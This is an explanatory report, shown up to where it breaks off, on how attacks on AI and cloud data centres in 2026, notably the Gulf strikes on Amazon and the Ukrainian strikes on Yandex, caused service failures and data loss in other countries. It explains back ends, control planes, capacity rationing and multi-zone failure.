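# Attacks on AI infrastructure and why their consequences cross borders

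## What is specialised AI infrastructure, and when does an attack on it have consequences abroad?

Specialised AI infrastructure is the sites and platforms built or largely used for artificial intelligence. It includes the data centres where developers make AI models, the data centres that run the finished models, the plants that make the chips for both, and the online libraries from which anyone can download a model. Each of these is an AI facility. An attack on one is any deliberate act, physical or digital, that damages, disables, enters or alters it. If the attacker gains unauthorised access to systems, data or models, the attack is also a breach.

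In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. In *When data centres become targets*, written for the World Economic Forum, Jabbour describes the Gulf strikes as the first time in modern conflict that large commercial data centres were explicit physical targets. Most of the sites attacked in 2026 ran ordinary cloud services, and some of these also ran AI workloads.

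People who rely on such sites often live in another country. Residents of nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). An attack on a facility in one country can therefore cause a loss in another, which is called a spillover.

The definition depends on where a facility stands, not on who owns it, and facilities are often in a different country from their owners. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies headquartered in Switzerland link to nine of them, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam's firms link to one, while its territory hosts four. If a drone hits an American company's data centre in the Emirates, the company's losses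 in the United States are therefore a spillover, but an Emirati bank's lost day of business is not. This can seem backwards, but it assigns every loss to a definite place.

### What each kind of facility supplies

Training is the process that makes a model. A developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through thousands of linked chips, called a training cluster, and the process adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs are good enough. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Users abroad do not depend on the training cluster from day to day. If it stops, they keep using the current model, and the next one arrives late.

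Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. When an inference data centre stops, users in other countries notice within seconds. Companies gain speed and save on bandwidth by putting inference near the people who use it, whereas a training run can sit almost anywhere, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference, serving around one billion users worldwide, and the rest for research and training.

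A chip plant supplies hardware to data centres in other countries. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind AI models. If a plant stops production, chips already in use abroad keep working, and the harm comes later, when new chips are not delivered.

The last kind, the model repository, is a website where developers upload weights and code for users anywhere to download. The American company Hugging Face runs the best-known one. An outage at a repository has little effect on users who already have copies, but systems that download the files each time they start cannot start until it ends.

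### How AI sites differ from ordinary cloud sites

An ordinary cloud data centre rents out storage and general computing. Email, payment, mapping and company record systems run there, mostly on central processing units, the general-purpose chips also found in laptops. AI work needs dense clusters of graphics processing units or similar chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that a rack of ordinary servers draws five to fifteen kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw more than a hundred. The extra heat requires different cooling, and many existing buildings cannot be refitted to provide it.

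After an attack, a payment service can move to almost any data centre that has a copy of its data, but a large AI model can move only to a site with suitable chips, enough power for them and spare capacity.

Many sites run both ordinary cloud services and AI. Owners are refitting older cloud data centres to hold a mixture of chips, and two of the Yandex sites ran everyday cloud services and AI together, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A strike on a mixed site may stop a taxi app and a training run at once. If people abroad then lose the taxi app, they are harmed by the loss of a cloud service, which is little evidence of how much they depend on AI.

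### How a cloud service survives the loss of a building

Cloud providers plan for data centres to fail. A provider groups its data centres in one area into a cloud region and divides the region into availability zones, each with its own power supply, so that a fire or a burnt-out transformer takes down only one zone. Failover means moving the work to another site when the first one stops. It requires an up-to-date copy of the data and enough free machines at the second site.

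Zones in the same region are fairly close together, which is fine for withstanding accidents but much less so for withstanding war. Jabbour's lesson from the Gulf is that if an attack disables several zones of a region at once, the work has to move to another region, which may be in another country. A data residency rule, meaning a law or licence condition that keeps certain data inside a country's borders, can prohibit that move, so a customer may have a working backup site but not be allowed to use it.

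Failover also depends on the control plane, the systems that log users in, direct traffic, and start or move jobs on the machines that do the computing. If an attack damages a region that hosts part of a provider's control plane, it can interrupt services in other countries for a while even though the machines there are intact, because nobody can log in to them or start anything on them.

### Stopping, copying and altering

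According to Brookings, an attacker can compromise an AI data centre by stealing weights or other intellectual property, by sabotaging it, or by gaining covert access for surveillance or manipulation. To work out who suffers abroad, it helps to sort attacks by whether they shut down the facility, copy its contents or alter them.

An attack that stops AI infrastructure from working shuts down machines in one place. The loss reaches other countries only through people's links to that place, such as a service they used, a delivery they expected or shares they owned. It ends when engineers repair the site or move the work elsewhere. However, repairs cannot recover data if the only copy was destroyed. In September 2026, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only at two of the damaged Gulf sites.

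Copying, by contrast, leaves the original in place and the facility running, so the owner may not know that anything has happened. Stolen weights can run wherever someone has the chips for them, so the harm can fall on a country that never bought anything from the victim or had any other link to the facility. Repairing the site does not undo that harm. The main practical limit is the computing power needed to run the largest models, but this limit does not apply to stolen passwords or customer records, which any laptop can open.

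An alteration to a model or file affects everyone who uses the altered version. If an intruder changes a model in an inference data centre, everyone who sends it requests gets the changed answers. If the intruder changes a file in a repository, the change enters the system of anyone who downloads that file, in any country, and stays there even after the repository corrects its own copy. Because an altered service keeps running, its users have no reason to look for another, as they would immediately after an outage.

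A drone strike can only stop infrastructure from working, but a breach can produce all three effects, for instance when an intruder copies a model and then wipes the servers.

### From the attack to the remaining loss

The size of a spillover depends on five things in sequence: the attack, the function it disables, the users abroad who relied on that function, the substitutes available to them, and the loss that remains after they switch. A substitute is another supplier, site or method that can do the same work. The sequence can end early. For example, a huge fire at a site with no foreign users causes no spillover through its services, and a total outage causes hardly any if a backup takes over instantly.

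In a hypothetical case, a data centre in country A runs a model that reads chest X-rays. Hospitals in country B send it 50,000 scans a day, and hospitals in country C send it 10,000. An attack stops the site for ten days.

B's hospitals have a contract that lets them use a second site, in country D, which takes a day to start up and then handles 30,000 of their scans daily. Over the ten days, the second site reads 270,000 of their 500,000 scans, and the other 230,000 (46%) go unread. C's data residency rule allows patient scans to be sent only to A. Its only substitute is its own radiologists, who can read an extra 3,000 scans a day by working late. Over the ten days, they read 30,000 of its 100,000 scans, and the other 70,000 (70%) go unread.

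So the smaller user loses the larger share because of a rule that C itself made. The substitutes also cost money, in overtime and in fees to the second site. And if the site in D makes room for B's scans by slowing down service to its existing customers, those customers bear some of B's loss.

The losses would have been different if the attack had had a different effect. If the attackers had altered the model so that it missed small tumours, the site would have kept running, and the hospitals would have sent all 60,000 scans a day without seeking a substitute. The loss would have grown until a radiologist noticed something odd. If the attackers had only copied the model, the hospitals would have received their results as usual, and the loss would have fallen on the developer and perhaps on patients whose scans were in the stolen files.

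### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising. It was 78% of the computing power acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news account of the same data. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of them are weaker models.

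Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models a large part of the world uses, rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies. An attack on a cloud company's site can therefore also affect an AI developer's customers.

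The largest single site that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, and its chips have the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Colossus 2 therefore holds roughly 7% of the total, and the true share is lower because the world's stock has grown since May. The fifth-largest site holds under 4%. Losing one site would remove only a small part of the world's AI computing power, but it could remove much more of what a particular company or country depends on.

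Geography also gives some protection. Vogt and Kollars argue in their Modern War Institute article that the United States and China are safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks because most of their data centres are inside their own borders. The strikes on Amazon's and Yandex's sites happened outside both countries. Location gives less protection against a breach, which attackers can carry out remotely from another country.

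All these numbers are estimates, and some are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site's true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the published figure about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is about 890 to 1,740 megawatts. The figures also go out of date quickly. The same page, from early November, still listed Colossus 2 in second place at 946 megawatts, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The list is also far from complete. In September 2026, the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. It has since grown to 99 sites, but smaller ones are hard to find.

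The ownership figures don't show where chips are located or who rents them, and this gap matters more for spillovers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so an American company's chips in Malaysia count as the American company's. The estimates also omit chips smuggled into China, which may explain part of the difference between China's 5% share by ownership and its 10% share by location. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total.

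Epoch AI also counts only the AI chips at a site. An ordinary cloud data centre that handles a country's payments would therefore count as zero, and a mixed site like Yandex's is counted only for its AI chips. Chip counts and satellite images don't show whose requests a site handles. Cloud providers know this but seldom publish it, so outsiders mostly learn which countries relied on a site after it has stopped working.

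## Why did services fail in six other countries when Russian data centres were hit?

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, and people in six other countries then had trouble ordering taxis and food. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs a search engine, a cloud business and an AI assistant called Alice. Its Yandex Go app handles taxis and deliveries in Russia and several nearby countries. The damaged sites held machines for training AI, but almost all the losses reported abroad involved ordinary cloud services.

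### Three strikes in four days

The first strike, on Thursday 8 October, shut down Yandex's data centre at Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that NetBlocks, which monitors internet connections, measured Yandex's network at about 70% of its normal connectivity that day. Yandex said it had moved the site's work to its other data centres and that these were running normally. It also warned cloud customers that they might not be able to start anything new there.

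The second strike, a day later, disabled part of a site in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. On Sunday 11 October, a third strike took the whole site at Vladimir, east of Moscow, offline (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026). Ukraine said the strikes were a response to Russian attacks on its own data centres.

Antoniuk reports that Yandex had five data centres, while Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) gives six. Six is very probably right. Yandex Cloud announced in *Infrastructure updates* that it would open an availability zone in a new data centre during 2026, and its March 2026 product digest lists a new zone as launched. The figure of five probably predates the new zone. With six as the total, half of Yandex's data centres lost some or all of their capacity within four days.

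The sites were small by AI standards, but much of Russian daily life depended on them. InternetUA's *Росіяни скаржаться, що «Аліса» стала «тупішою» після українських ударів по дата-центрах «Яндекса»* (2026) puts their combined capacity at 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw. Meduza lists problems with the app of a large restaurant chain, news websites, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some users of Yandex Pay, the company's payment service, could not access their money, and one complained of having none left for food.

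### What stopped outside Russia

Yandex's services began failing in Kazakhstan on the morning of 11 October, after the strike on Vladimir, according to Forbes.kz's *Сбои в работе сервисов «Яндекса» затронули Казахстан* (2026). Users could not order taxis, meals or groceries, and scooter rentals also had problems. Drivers and couriers received no orders, and restaurants and shops lost some of their customers. By the evening people could book taxis again, though some functions still worked only in part, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Yandex Drone Attack*. This may not have been the first such outage, since *В Казахстане снова произошел сбой в работе «Яндекс Go»*, in the Atyrau newspaper Ak Zhaiyk, called it a repeat.

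Users in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan got errors when they tried to book a ride, and the app had trouble showing fares. Some people in the region also could not reach customer support, according to Radio Azattyk's *Сервисы «Яндекса» дали сбой в трех странах Центральной Азии*. Meduza mentions similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia, but nobody seems to have published how many people had them or for how long.

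*Yandex Services Resume in Kazakhstan* (Birbayeva, 2026) describes passengers in Almaty and Astana looking for other ways to get around. Kazakh passengers could use InDrive, a rival app on which passengers and drivers bargain over the fare, but it received so many extra orders that it ran short of drivers. Its founder, Arsen Tomsky, said that to attract drivers, the company had cut its commission to the minimum needed to cover mandatory taxes. He said it would probably also narrow the bargaining range to hold prices down.

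Yandex lost orders to inDrive during the outage, but inDrive gave up part of its income on each ride. Drivers with both apps could keep working, perhaps at better fares, while drivers who used only Yandex earned nothing until the evening. The Times of Central Asia found no reliable estimate of total losses for Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan or Uzbekistan, and it was unclear whether Yandex would compensate drivers and restaurants.

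### A shared back end abroad

Kazakhstan requires companies to store its citizens' personal data inside the country, and many Kazakhs asked why damage in Russia had stopped their taxis. Yandex's Kazakh branch replied that it kept users' personal data on servers in Kazakhstan and in other jurisdictions with appropriate data protection. The branch did not say that the data stayed only in Kazakhstan, and members of parliament soon asked for a check on whether transfers abroad had been lawful, as JasAlash.kz reported in *"Яндекс" жүйесіндегі ақау* (2026).

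According to Birbayeva, the Kazakh ministry for AI and digital development confirmed that the servers holding Kazakh users' personal data had worked normally throughout, even though taxi services failed. The ministry said that storing data in a country and keeping a service running there are separate tasks.

The explanation lies in the back end, which is the part of a service that runs on the company's servers and that users never see. A simplified taxi ride in Almaty goes like this:

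1. The passenger's phone sends a location, a destination and an account number.
2. A server looks up the account.
3. Another server finds free drivers nearby and works out how long each would take to arrive.
4. Another calculates the fare from the route, the traffic and the current demand.
5. The system offers the ride to a driver and waits for an answer.
6. After the ride, a payment server charges the passenger.

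A ride fails if any one step is unavailable, even if all the others run locally. If the account record is in Kazakhstan but the software for steps 3 to 5 runs in Russia, a strike in Russia stops the ride at step 3, and no car comes even though the passenger's record is safe.

Yandex confirmed that its products rely on components in several countries and that a failure in one country can affect functions in another. It did not say where each component was. The fare problems in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan suggest that at least step 4 depended on the damaged sites.

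A second copy of the data would not have helped much, because dispatching taxis depends on information that is only a few seconds old, such as drivers' locations. To keep the service running on its own, Kazakhstan would need a working copy of the dispatch software, enough machines to run it and a direct connection to the drivers' phones. But running one back end for many countries is cheaper, and engineers need to fix each fault only once, so companies have good reasons not to build a second system.

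Dmitry Pirogov, who heads Yandex's financial technology business, said on 11 October that the company also kept several copies of Yandex Pay account information and had found no records missing. Users were still temporarily unable to check their balances, pay or transfer money.

### A control plane abroad

A service can also fail when its back end is in the right country and undamaged, if the control plane that logs users in and starts jobs is abroad. Suppose that a hospital rents servers in its own country from a foreign cloud company whose login system runs abroad. If an attack destroys the login system, the following happens:

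- Staff who are already logged in carry on as before, because their computers hold a temporary pass.
- The passes expire, perhaps after an hour or perhaps after a day, and nobody can renew them.
- A server crashes for some unrelated reason, and the hospital cannot start a replacement.
- The hospital tries to move its work to another site, but the order to move also has to go through the control plane.

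The outage therefore spreads gradually through a building where every machine still works, whereas the failure of a shared back end stops service for everyone at once.

An accident at Amazon in October 2025 shows this effect on a large scale. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, explains it in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). Two automated programs were updating the same list of network addresses. One fell behind and wrote an outdated version over a newer one. The other then deleted that outdated version, which left no address for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. For almost three hours, programs could not find the database in that region, although nobody had damaged any machines.

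As expected in a control plane failure, virtual machines that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy, but starting new ones did not work normally again until about fourteen hours after the fault began. The delay occurred because the system that assigns new machines to physical servers depended on DynamoDB and had fallen badly behind.

The clearest evidence that such a failure can cross borders comes from Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large amounts of data. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every Amazon region could not run queries if they logged in with one common type of Amazon credential, because Redshift's software checked those credentials with a system in Virginia. Customers in the same regions and on the same kind of machines who used locally stored logins were unaffected.

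Most of the harm abroad that day arose more simply, because foreign companies had put all or part of their back ends in Virginia and their services failed along with the region. In Britain, for example, Lloyds Bank customers had trouble reaching their accounts. So a single event can cause losses abroad through a shared back end and a shared control plane at once, and users who see only an error message cannot tell which has failed.

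AI services have control planes too. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed new monitoring software on its server clusters, which overloaded the clusters' control planes with requests until they stopped responding. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours, although the machines that run the models were fine, as the machines at Amazon had been. OpenAI says its engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the software.

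There is little sign that this mechanism caused the taxi failures in Central Asia. Yandex warned cloud customers on 8 October that they might not be able to create new resources, which is a typical symptom of a damaged control plane. But a company short of machines will also deliberately stop customers from starting new work, and later events at Yandex fit a shortage better.

### A shared pool that runs short

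Cloud companies pool the machines at their various sites for failover. If too few machines are free, the company decides which customers go without.

Suppose that an attack displaces 100 units of work, a unit being some fixed amount of computing, and that the surviving sites have 60 units to spare. Of the displaced work, 50 units are live requests from the company's home country, such as taxi orders and payments, and 20 are live requests from abroad. The other 30 are jobs for home customers that can wait, such as overnight reports. The company can fill its 60 spare units in several ways:

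| Rule | Live work at home (50) | Live work abroad (20) | Jobs that can wait (30) | Share of live work abroad that is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut everything equally | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Live requests first | 43 | 17 | 0 | 14% |
| Live requests at home, then live requests abroad | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| All home work first | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The physical damage is the same in every row, but the loss abroad ranges from 14% to 100%. Foreign users lose the least when the company prioritises urgent work wherever it comes from, and the most when the company or its government puts home customers first.

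The company could also spread the shortage more widely. If its surviving sites were already handling 300 units for other customers, the displaced customers' 100 units would raise total demand to 400, against a capacity of 360. Cutting everyone's service by 10% would bring the load down to capacity, with displaced customers losing 10 units and customers who never used the damaged site losing 30. A strike can therefore slow down a business in a third country even if the damaged building never handled any of its work.

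The shortage can be worse for AI because AI work cannot run on spare general-purpose servers. Suppose 40 of the 100 displaced units are AI work, but only 10 of the 60 spare units are on AI chips. The total shortage is still 40 units, but AI users lose 30 of their 40 units (75%), while everyone else loses 10 of 60 (about 17%).

#### Why the third strike mattered more than the first

A small reserve can cover most of the loss of one data centre, but the shortfall grows quickly if more are lost. BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* mentions a reserve of 10% of computing capacity. For a rough calculation, suppose there are six equal sites, each 90% full, so that total demand equals the capacity of 5.4 sites. If one site is lost, the other five can handle all but 7% of the demand. The shortfall rises to 26% if two are lost and 44% if three are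 lost.

Yandex's sites differ in size, and Kaluga lost only part of its equipment, so the true figures were different, but the pattern resembles what happened. After the first strike, Yandex moved its work and reported that the other sites were running normally. The widespread failures abroad came after the third strike. Sasovo was the smallest of the three sites, with 12 megawatts, which probably made its loss easier to absorb. Yandex later said it had invested in reserve capacity and equipment before the attacks, according to East Money's *俄罗斯Yandex因数据中心遭袭击撤回2026年业绩指引* (2026). If so, the reserve was too small to cover strikes on three sites in four days, or Yandex could not bring it into use quickly enough.

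Taxi booking in Kazakhstan came back on the evening of 11 October, while the Vladimir site was still offline, so the dispatch software must have been running somewhere else by then. Yandex said that when servers fail, it transfers their tasks to other machines, which takes time. The most likely explanation is that booking failed because the Kazakh service shared a back end with Russia, and stayed down for most of a day because Yandex had to find room for that back end on fewer machines. Nothing published so far suggests that Yandex put Russian users first.

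#### What Yandex rationed

The rationing is easiest to see in Yandex's AI services for businesses. Most of them were working again by 14 October, according to Karymova (2026), in *Yandex Cloud*. Customers could use speech recognition and send requests to Yandex's own models and to Chinese models it hosts, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Automated workflows, batch processing (in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later) and models running on servers reserved for a single customer were still off. A version of the search service that returns its results later was available only between midnight and 6 a.m.

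This is close to the "live requests first" rule in the table. Yandex gave priority to people who were waiting for an answer and moved some of the work that could wait to the night, when demand is low and machines are idle. Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, also reported that customers might face limits on creating new resources or increasing their current use.

Reserving servers may protect customers less than they expect. They pay to avoid sharing, and the reservation guarantees them a particular set of machines, but it is worth less if an attack disables those machines or if the company needs similar ones for many other customers. Yandex did not say why it put off restoring these services.

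OpenAI had a similar shortage by accident on 10 June 2025, when a routine update cut many of its AI servers off from the network. Some ChatGPT requests failed or were slow while others went through normally, and service improved over the day as engineers brought the servers back. Users in many countries had the same trouble because they used the same servers. Most could have switched to a rival's chatbot, but a business that had built its software around one company's model would have found it harder to switch, particularly if it had never tested another.

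#### Running out of network capacity

Network capacity is also shared, and an attacker can fill it without damaging anything. In May 2026 a flood of hostile traffic hit customers of Selectel, a Russian cloud company, in Almaty, Tashkent and Nairobi. In this kind of attack, many computers send a huge number of meaningless requests at once, overloading the connection or the machines that answer them, so genuine requests cannot get through. The service recovers when the flood stops or engineers filter it out.

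Almaty and Nairobi are more than 6,000 kilometres apart, so trouble in both suggests that either the customers shared something, such as a connection or a filtering system in one country, or the attackers flooded each city separately. In the first case, the losses in other countries were spillovers, like those from a shortage of servers. In the second, every loss happened where the attack did, so there was no spillover. The list of affected cities is not enough to tell which happened. Simultaneous failures in several countries show a common dependence only if the attack was in one place, as it was in Yandex's case, where the drones hit only Russian sites.

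### What happened to Alice and the training machines

Alice answers questions in an app, on smart speakers and on televisions, and it controls household devices. Its disruption is the best evidence from these strikes of how such attacks affect a finished AI model in everyday use. On 9 October, after the first two strikes, Alice's team said that some functions were unavailable and replies might be slow, as Kommersant reported in *В работе «Алисы» произошел сбой после атак на дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026). Some smart home devices also became unreliable.

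Kommersant reported that most functions had returned by 14 October, including image generation and a mode for complicated questions. Alarms, timers and weather forecasts worked again on the speakers, but phone calls did not, and bedtime stories and the baby monitor were still unstable. Access through the website and mobile app had only partly returned.

Alice remained partly available but was degraded for about a week. A count of services that are "up" or "down" would miss most of the losses. Slow answers take up users' time, and a speaker that can set a timer but can't place a call would still count as "up".

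Some users believe that the damage lasted longer, but their complaints alone are weak evidence that the strikes made Alice worse in the long run. InternetUA reported on 10 November that people found Alice had become slower and less accurate, with wrong stress on words and irrelevant search results. Complaints on Downdetector, a site where users report faults, had risen about fivefold in two weeks. A company short of AI chips could well switch to a smaller model or spend less computing on each answer, and users would notice problems like these. But the complaints began to climb only in late October, more than two weeks after the strikes, and some users also said that Alice's manner of speaking had changed. An ordinary update to the model could explain both.

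Alice's users abroad presumably had the same trouble as those in Russia, but none of these accounts reports on them separately, so the size of that spillover is unknown.

Yandex used three supercomputers at the damaged sites, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, to train new models, including its main language model, YandexGPT. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reports Yandex's statement that the attacks did not damage them. It places the three at Sasovo and Vladimir, and The Times of Central Asia places two of them in Sasovo, so the third was presumably at Vladimir.

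For more than two weeks, nobody outside Yandex knew whether its three supercomputers had survived. On 26 October the company said that they were undamaged and that it had removed them to set them up at separate new sites, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). This is Yandex's own account, and the company has an interest in reassuring its customers. Even if the account is accurate, the two machines at Sasovo had probably been idle for eighteen days by then, because the site had shut down on 8 October.

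Users in Kazakhstan or Serbia would not have noticed a pause in training, since it only delays the next model. But training and everyday use can compete for chips. Yandex said that the supercomputers would continue to support its services as well as train models, so in a shortage it could use some of their chips for Alice and delay the next model. There is no public information on whether it did so in October.

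### Back in service, with less to spare

Taxi service in Almaty resumed within a day, but the data centres could take months to restore. Replacement equipment could take up to half a year to arrive, according to Radio Azattyk's *Восстановление дата-центров «Яндекса» после атак может занять месяцы*. On 29 October Yandex withdrew its 2026 forecasts, including one of about 20% revenue growth, because the attacks had made its results for the rest of the year hard to predict, Meduza reported in *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026).

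In November Yandex was still spreading its computing over more independent sites in different Russian regions, according to Moscow News Agency's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить 2,84% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*. With more sites, a single strike removes a smaller share of its computing capacity. But if the shared back-end software that dispatches taxis in Kazakhstan still runs only in Russia, Kazakh passengers depend on Russia as much as they did before. Until the new sites replace the capacity Yandex lost, it also has less spare capacity than it had on 7 October, so a smaller fault, even an accidental one, could stop the taxis again.

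## What happens to customers whose data is held at a damaged site?

Kazakh passengers could book taxis again within a day, but some of Yandex's cloud customers will never get their data back. Moscow News Agency reported in November that the company could not restore 2.84% of the customer data in Yandex Cloud. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had similar losses over a much longer period. They mostly lost ordinary cloud services. SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running AI models, was one of dozens of services with faults on the first day, according to IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), but the losses that companies later described involved databases, apps and business software.

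### From a power fault to permanent loss

On Sunday 1 March 2026, Amazon Web Services reported a "localized power issue" in one of the three availability zones of its region in the United Arab Emirates. It expected recovery to take several hours and told customers to use the other two zones. MongoDB, an American company that runs customers' databases on Amazon's machines, at first told those customers they did not need to do anything, according to its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

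The power was off because objects had struck the data centre and started a fire, and the fire department had shut off the mains supply and the generators, The Stack reported. A second zone failed within a day. Late on 2 March, US time, Amazon said drones had hit two of its Emirati sites directly. A third drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

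Amazon's advice had changed completely by then. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's statement that night, shows Amazon recommending that customers back up their data and consider moving to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Amazon also gave priority to repairing the tools customers needed to leave. The earlier advice may have hurt some customers, because anyone who followed it on Sunday and picked one of the other two Emirati zones at random had an even chance of choosing the one that failed next.

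Customers in Bahrain had more time. On 2 March MongoDB's databases there were still working, though some had less capacity than usual, and the company recommended copying backups to another region. By 26 March customers could no longer make changes to their databases in Bahrain. By 1 April the databases had stopped, and customers could neither move them nor restore them from backups held there. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that a second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. A customer with data only in Bahrain therefore had between three and four weeks to copy it out, without being able to predict the course of the war.

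At the end of April, Amazon said repairs would take several more months. Some work in the Emirates was still running normally, according to Tom's Hardware, but Amazon no longer considered the region reliable enough for customers' applications.

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, a claim CNBC could not verify (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Amazon's services seemed unaffected, because the company had long since moved customers elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

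On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in one of the three Emirati zones or only in the Bahrain region. It was still trying to recover data in the other two Emirati zones. In its update, which StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* reproduces, Amazon lists both as affected but does not explain what happened to the one that had been working normally in early March. It promised more news about the Emirates "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027.

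Amazon also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. This is the best evidence that substitutes worked, but it comes from the company whose sites failed, and "most" could mean 55% or 99%. Unlike Yandex, which published a percentage, Amazon did not say how much data was lost.

Even the length of the outage is easy to get wrong. Pingoru, which tracks status pages, lists the incident as resolved on 21 April, after 49 days. MongoDB marked it as resolved on 3 September, but said in the same notice that the incident was continuing and that the change was meant to make the status page easier to use. Statistics compiled from these pages would therefore show the outage ending after weeks or months, when it had not ended.

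### Why two lost zones were too many

Amazon divides the region into zones, and its main storage service, S3, by default spreads each file over at least three of them. On 1 March this design worked as intended, and S3 ran normally after the first Emirati zone lost power. According to Webhosting.today (2026), errors climbed only when the second zone failed, and customers then often could not store or retrieve data.

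One reason is that copies of a database have to agree. Suppose a bank keeps three copies of its accounts, one in each zone. If the copies lost contact and each kept accepting payments, a customer could spend the same money twice. Many databases therefore accept a change only if a majority of the copies, here two of the three, confirm it. If one zone burns down, the other two copies still form a majority. If two burn down, the last copy still has the bank's records intact but stops accepting payments, because its software can't distinguish a destroyed zone from a disconnected one that is still taking payments.

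MongoDB let its customers restore a majority of working copies by adding new ones in another region. If a customer has one surviving copy out of three and adds two abroad, three of the five copies on the list are working, which is enough to start again.

Some storage systems lose the data itself when two zones fail, because they save space by not keeping full copies. In a simplified example, a file consists of the numbers 7 and 5. The system stores 7 in the first zone, 5 in the second and their sum, 12, in the third. This takes half the space of three full copies, and any two zones are enough to work out the missing number. If only the 12 survives, the file could have been 7 and 5 or 10 and 2, and repairing the software can't recover the original.

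Computing capacity also runs short, as it did at Yandex. Even if three zones normally run at two-thirds of capacity, so that any two can handle the full workload, a single surviving zone can handle only half of it.

Planning for the loss of one zone is reasonable as long as failures are accidents. Suppose each of three zones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any day, independently of the others. Some zone will fail about once a year, but two will fail on the same day only about once in 900 years. In a war, failures are no longer independent, because someone who attacks one data centre is quite likely to attack another. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation for Bahrain, which was that the damage extended over several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand.

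Even customers in undamaged zones had trouble. The third Emirati zone kept its power, but some services there depended on the other two. In Bahrain, where Amazon had reported damage to only one site, the American software company Kong tried to restart its Middle East service in the remaining zones. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), its engineers could not proceed because essential Amazon services in Bahrain were not responding. They set up a temporary version from which customers could download their existing settings but not change them. The Amazon services may have been unresponsive because customers from both countries were rushing to the same machines, though Kong did not know the cause at the time.

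### Copying at once and copying later

According to MongoDB, customers who kept a working copy of their database in another region noticed little or nothing, while databases that ran only in the Emirates might be completely unavailable. How much a customer loses also depends on when it makes the copy.

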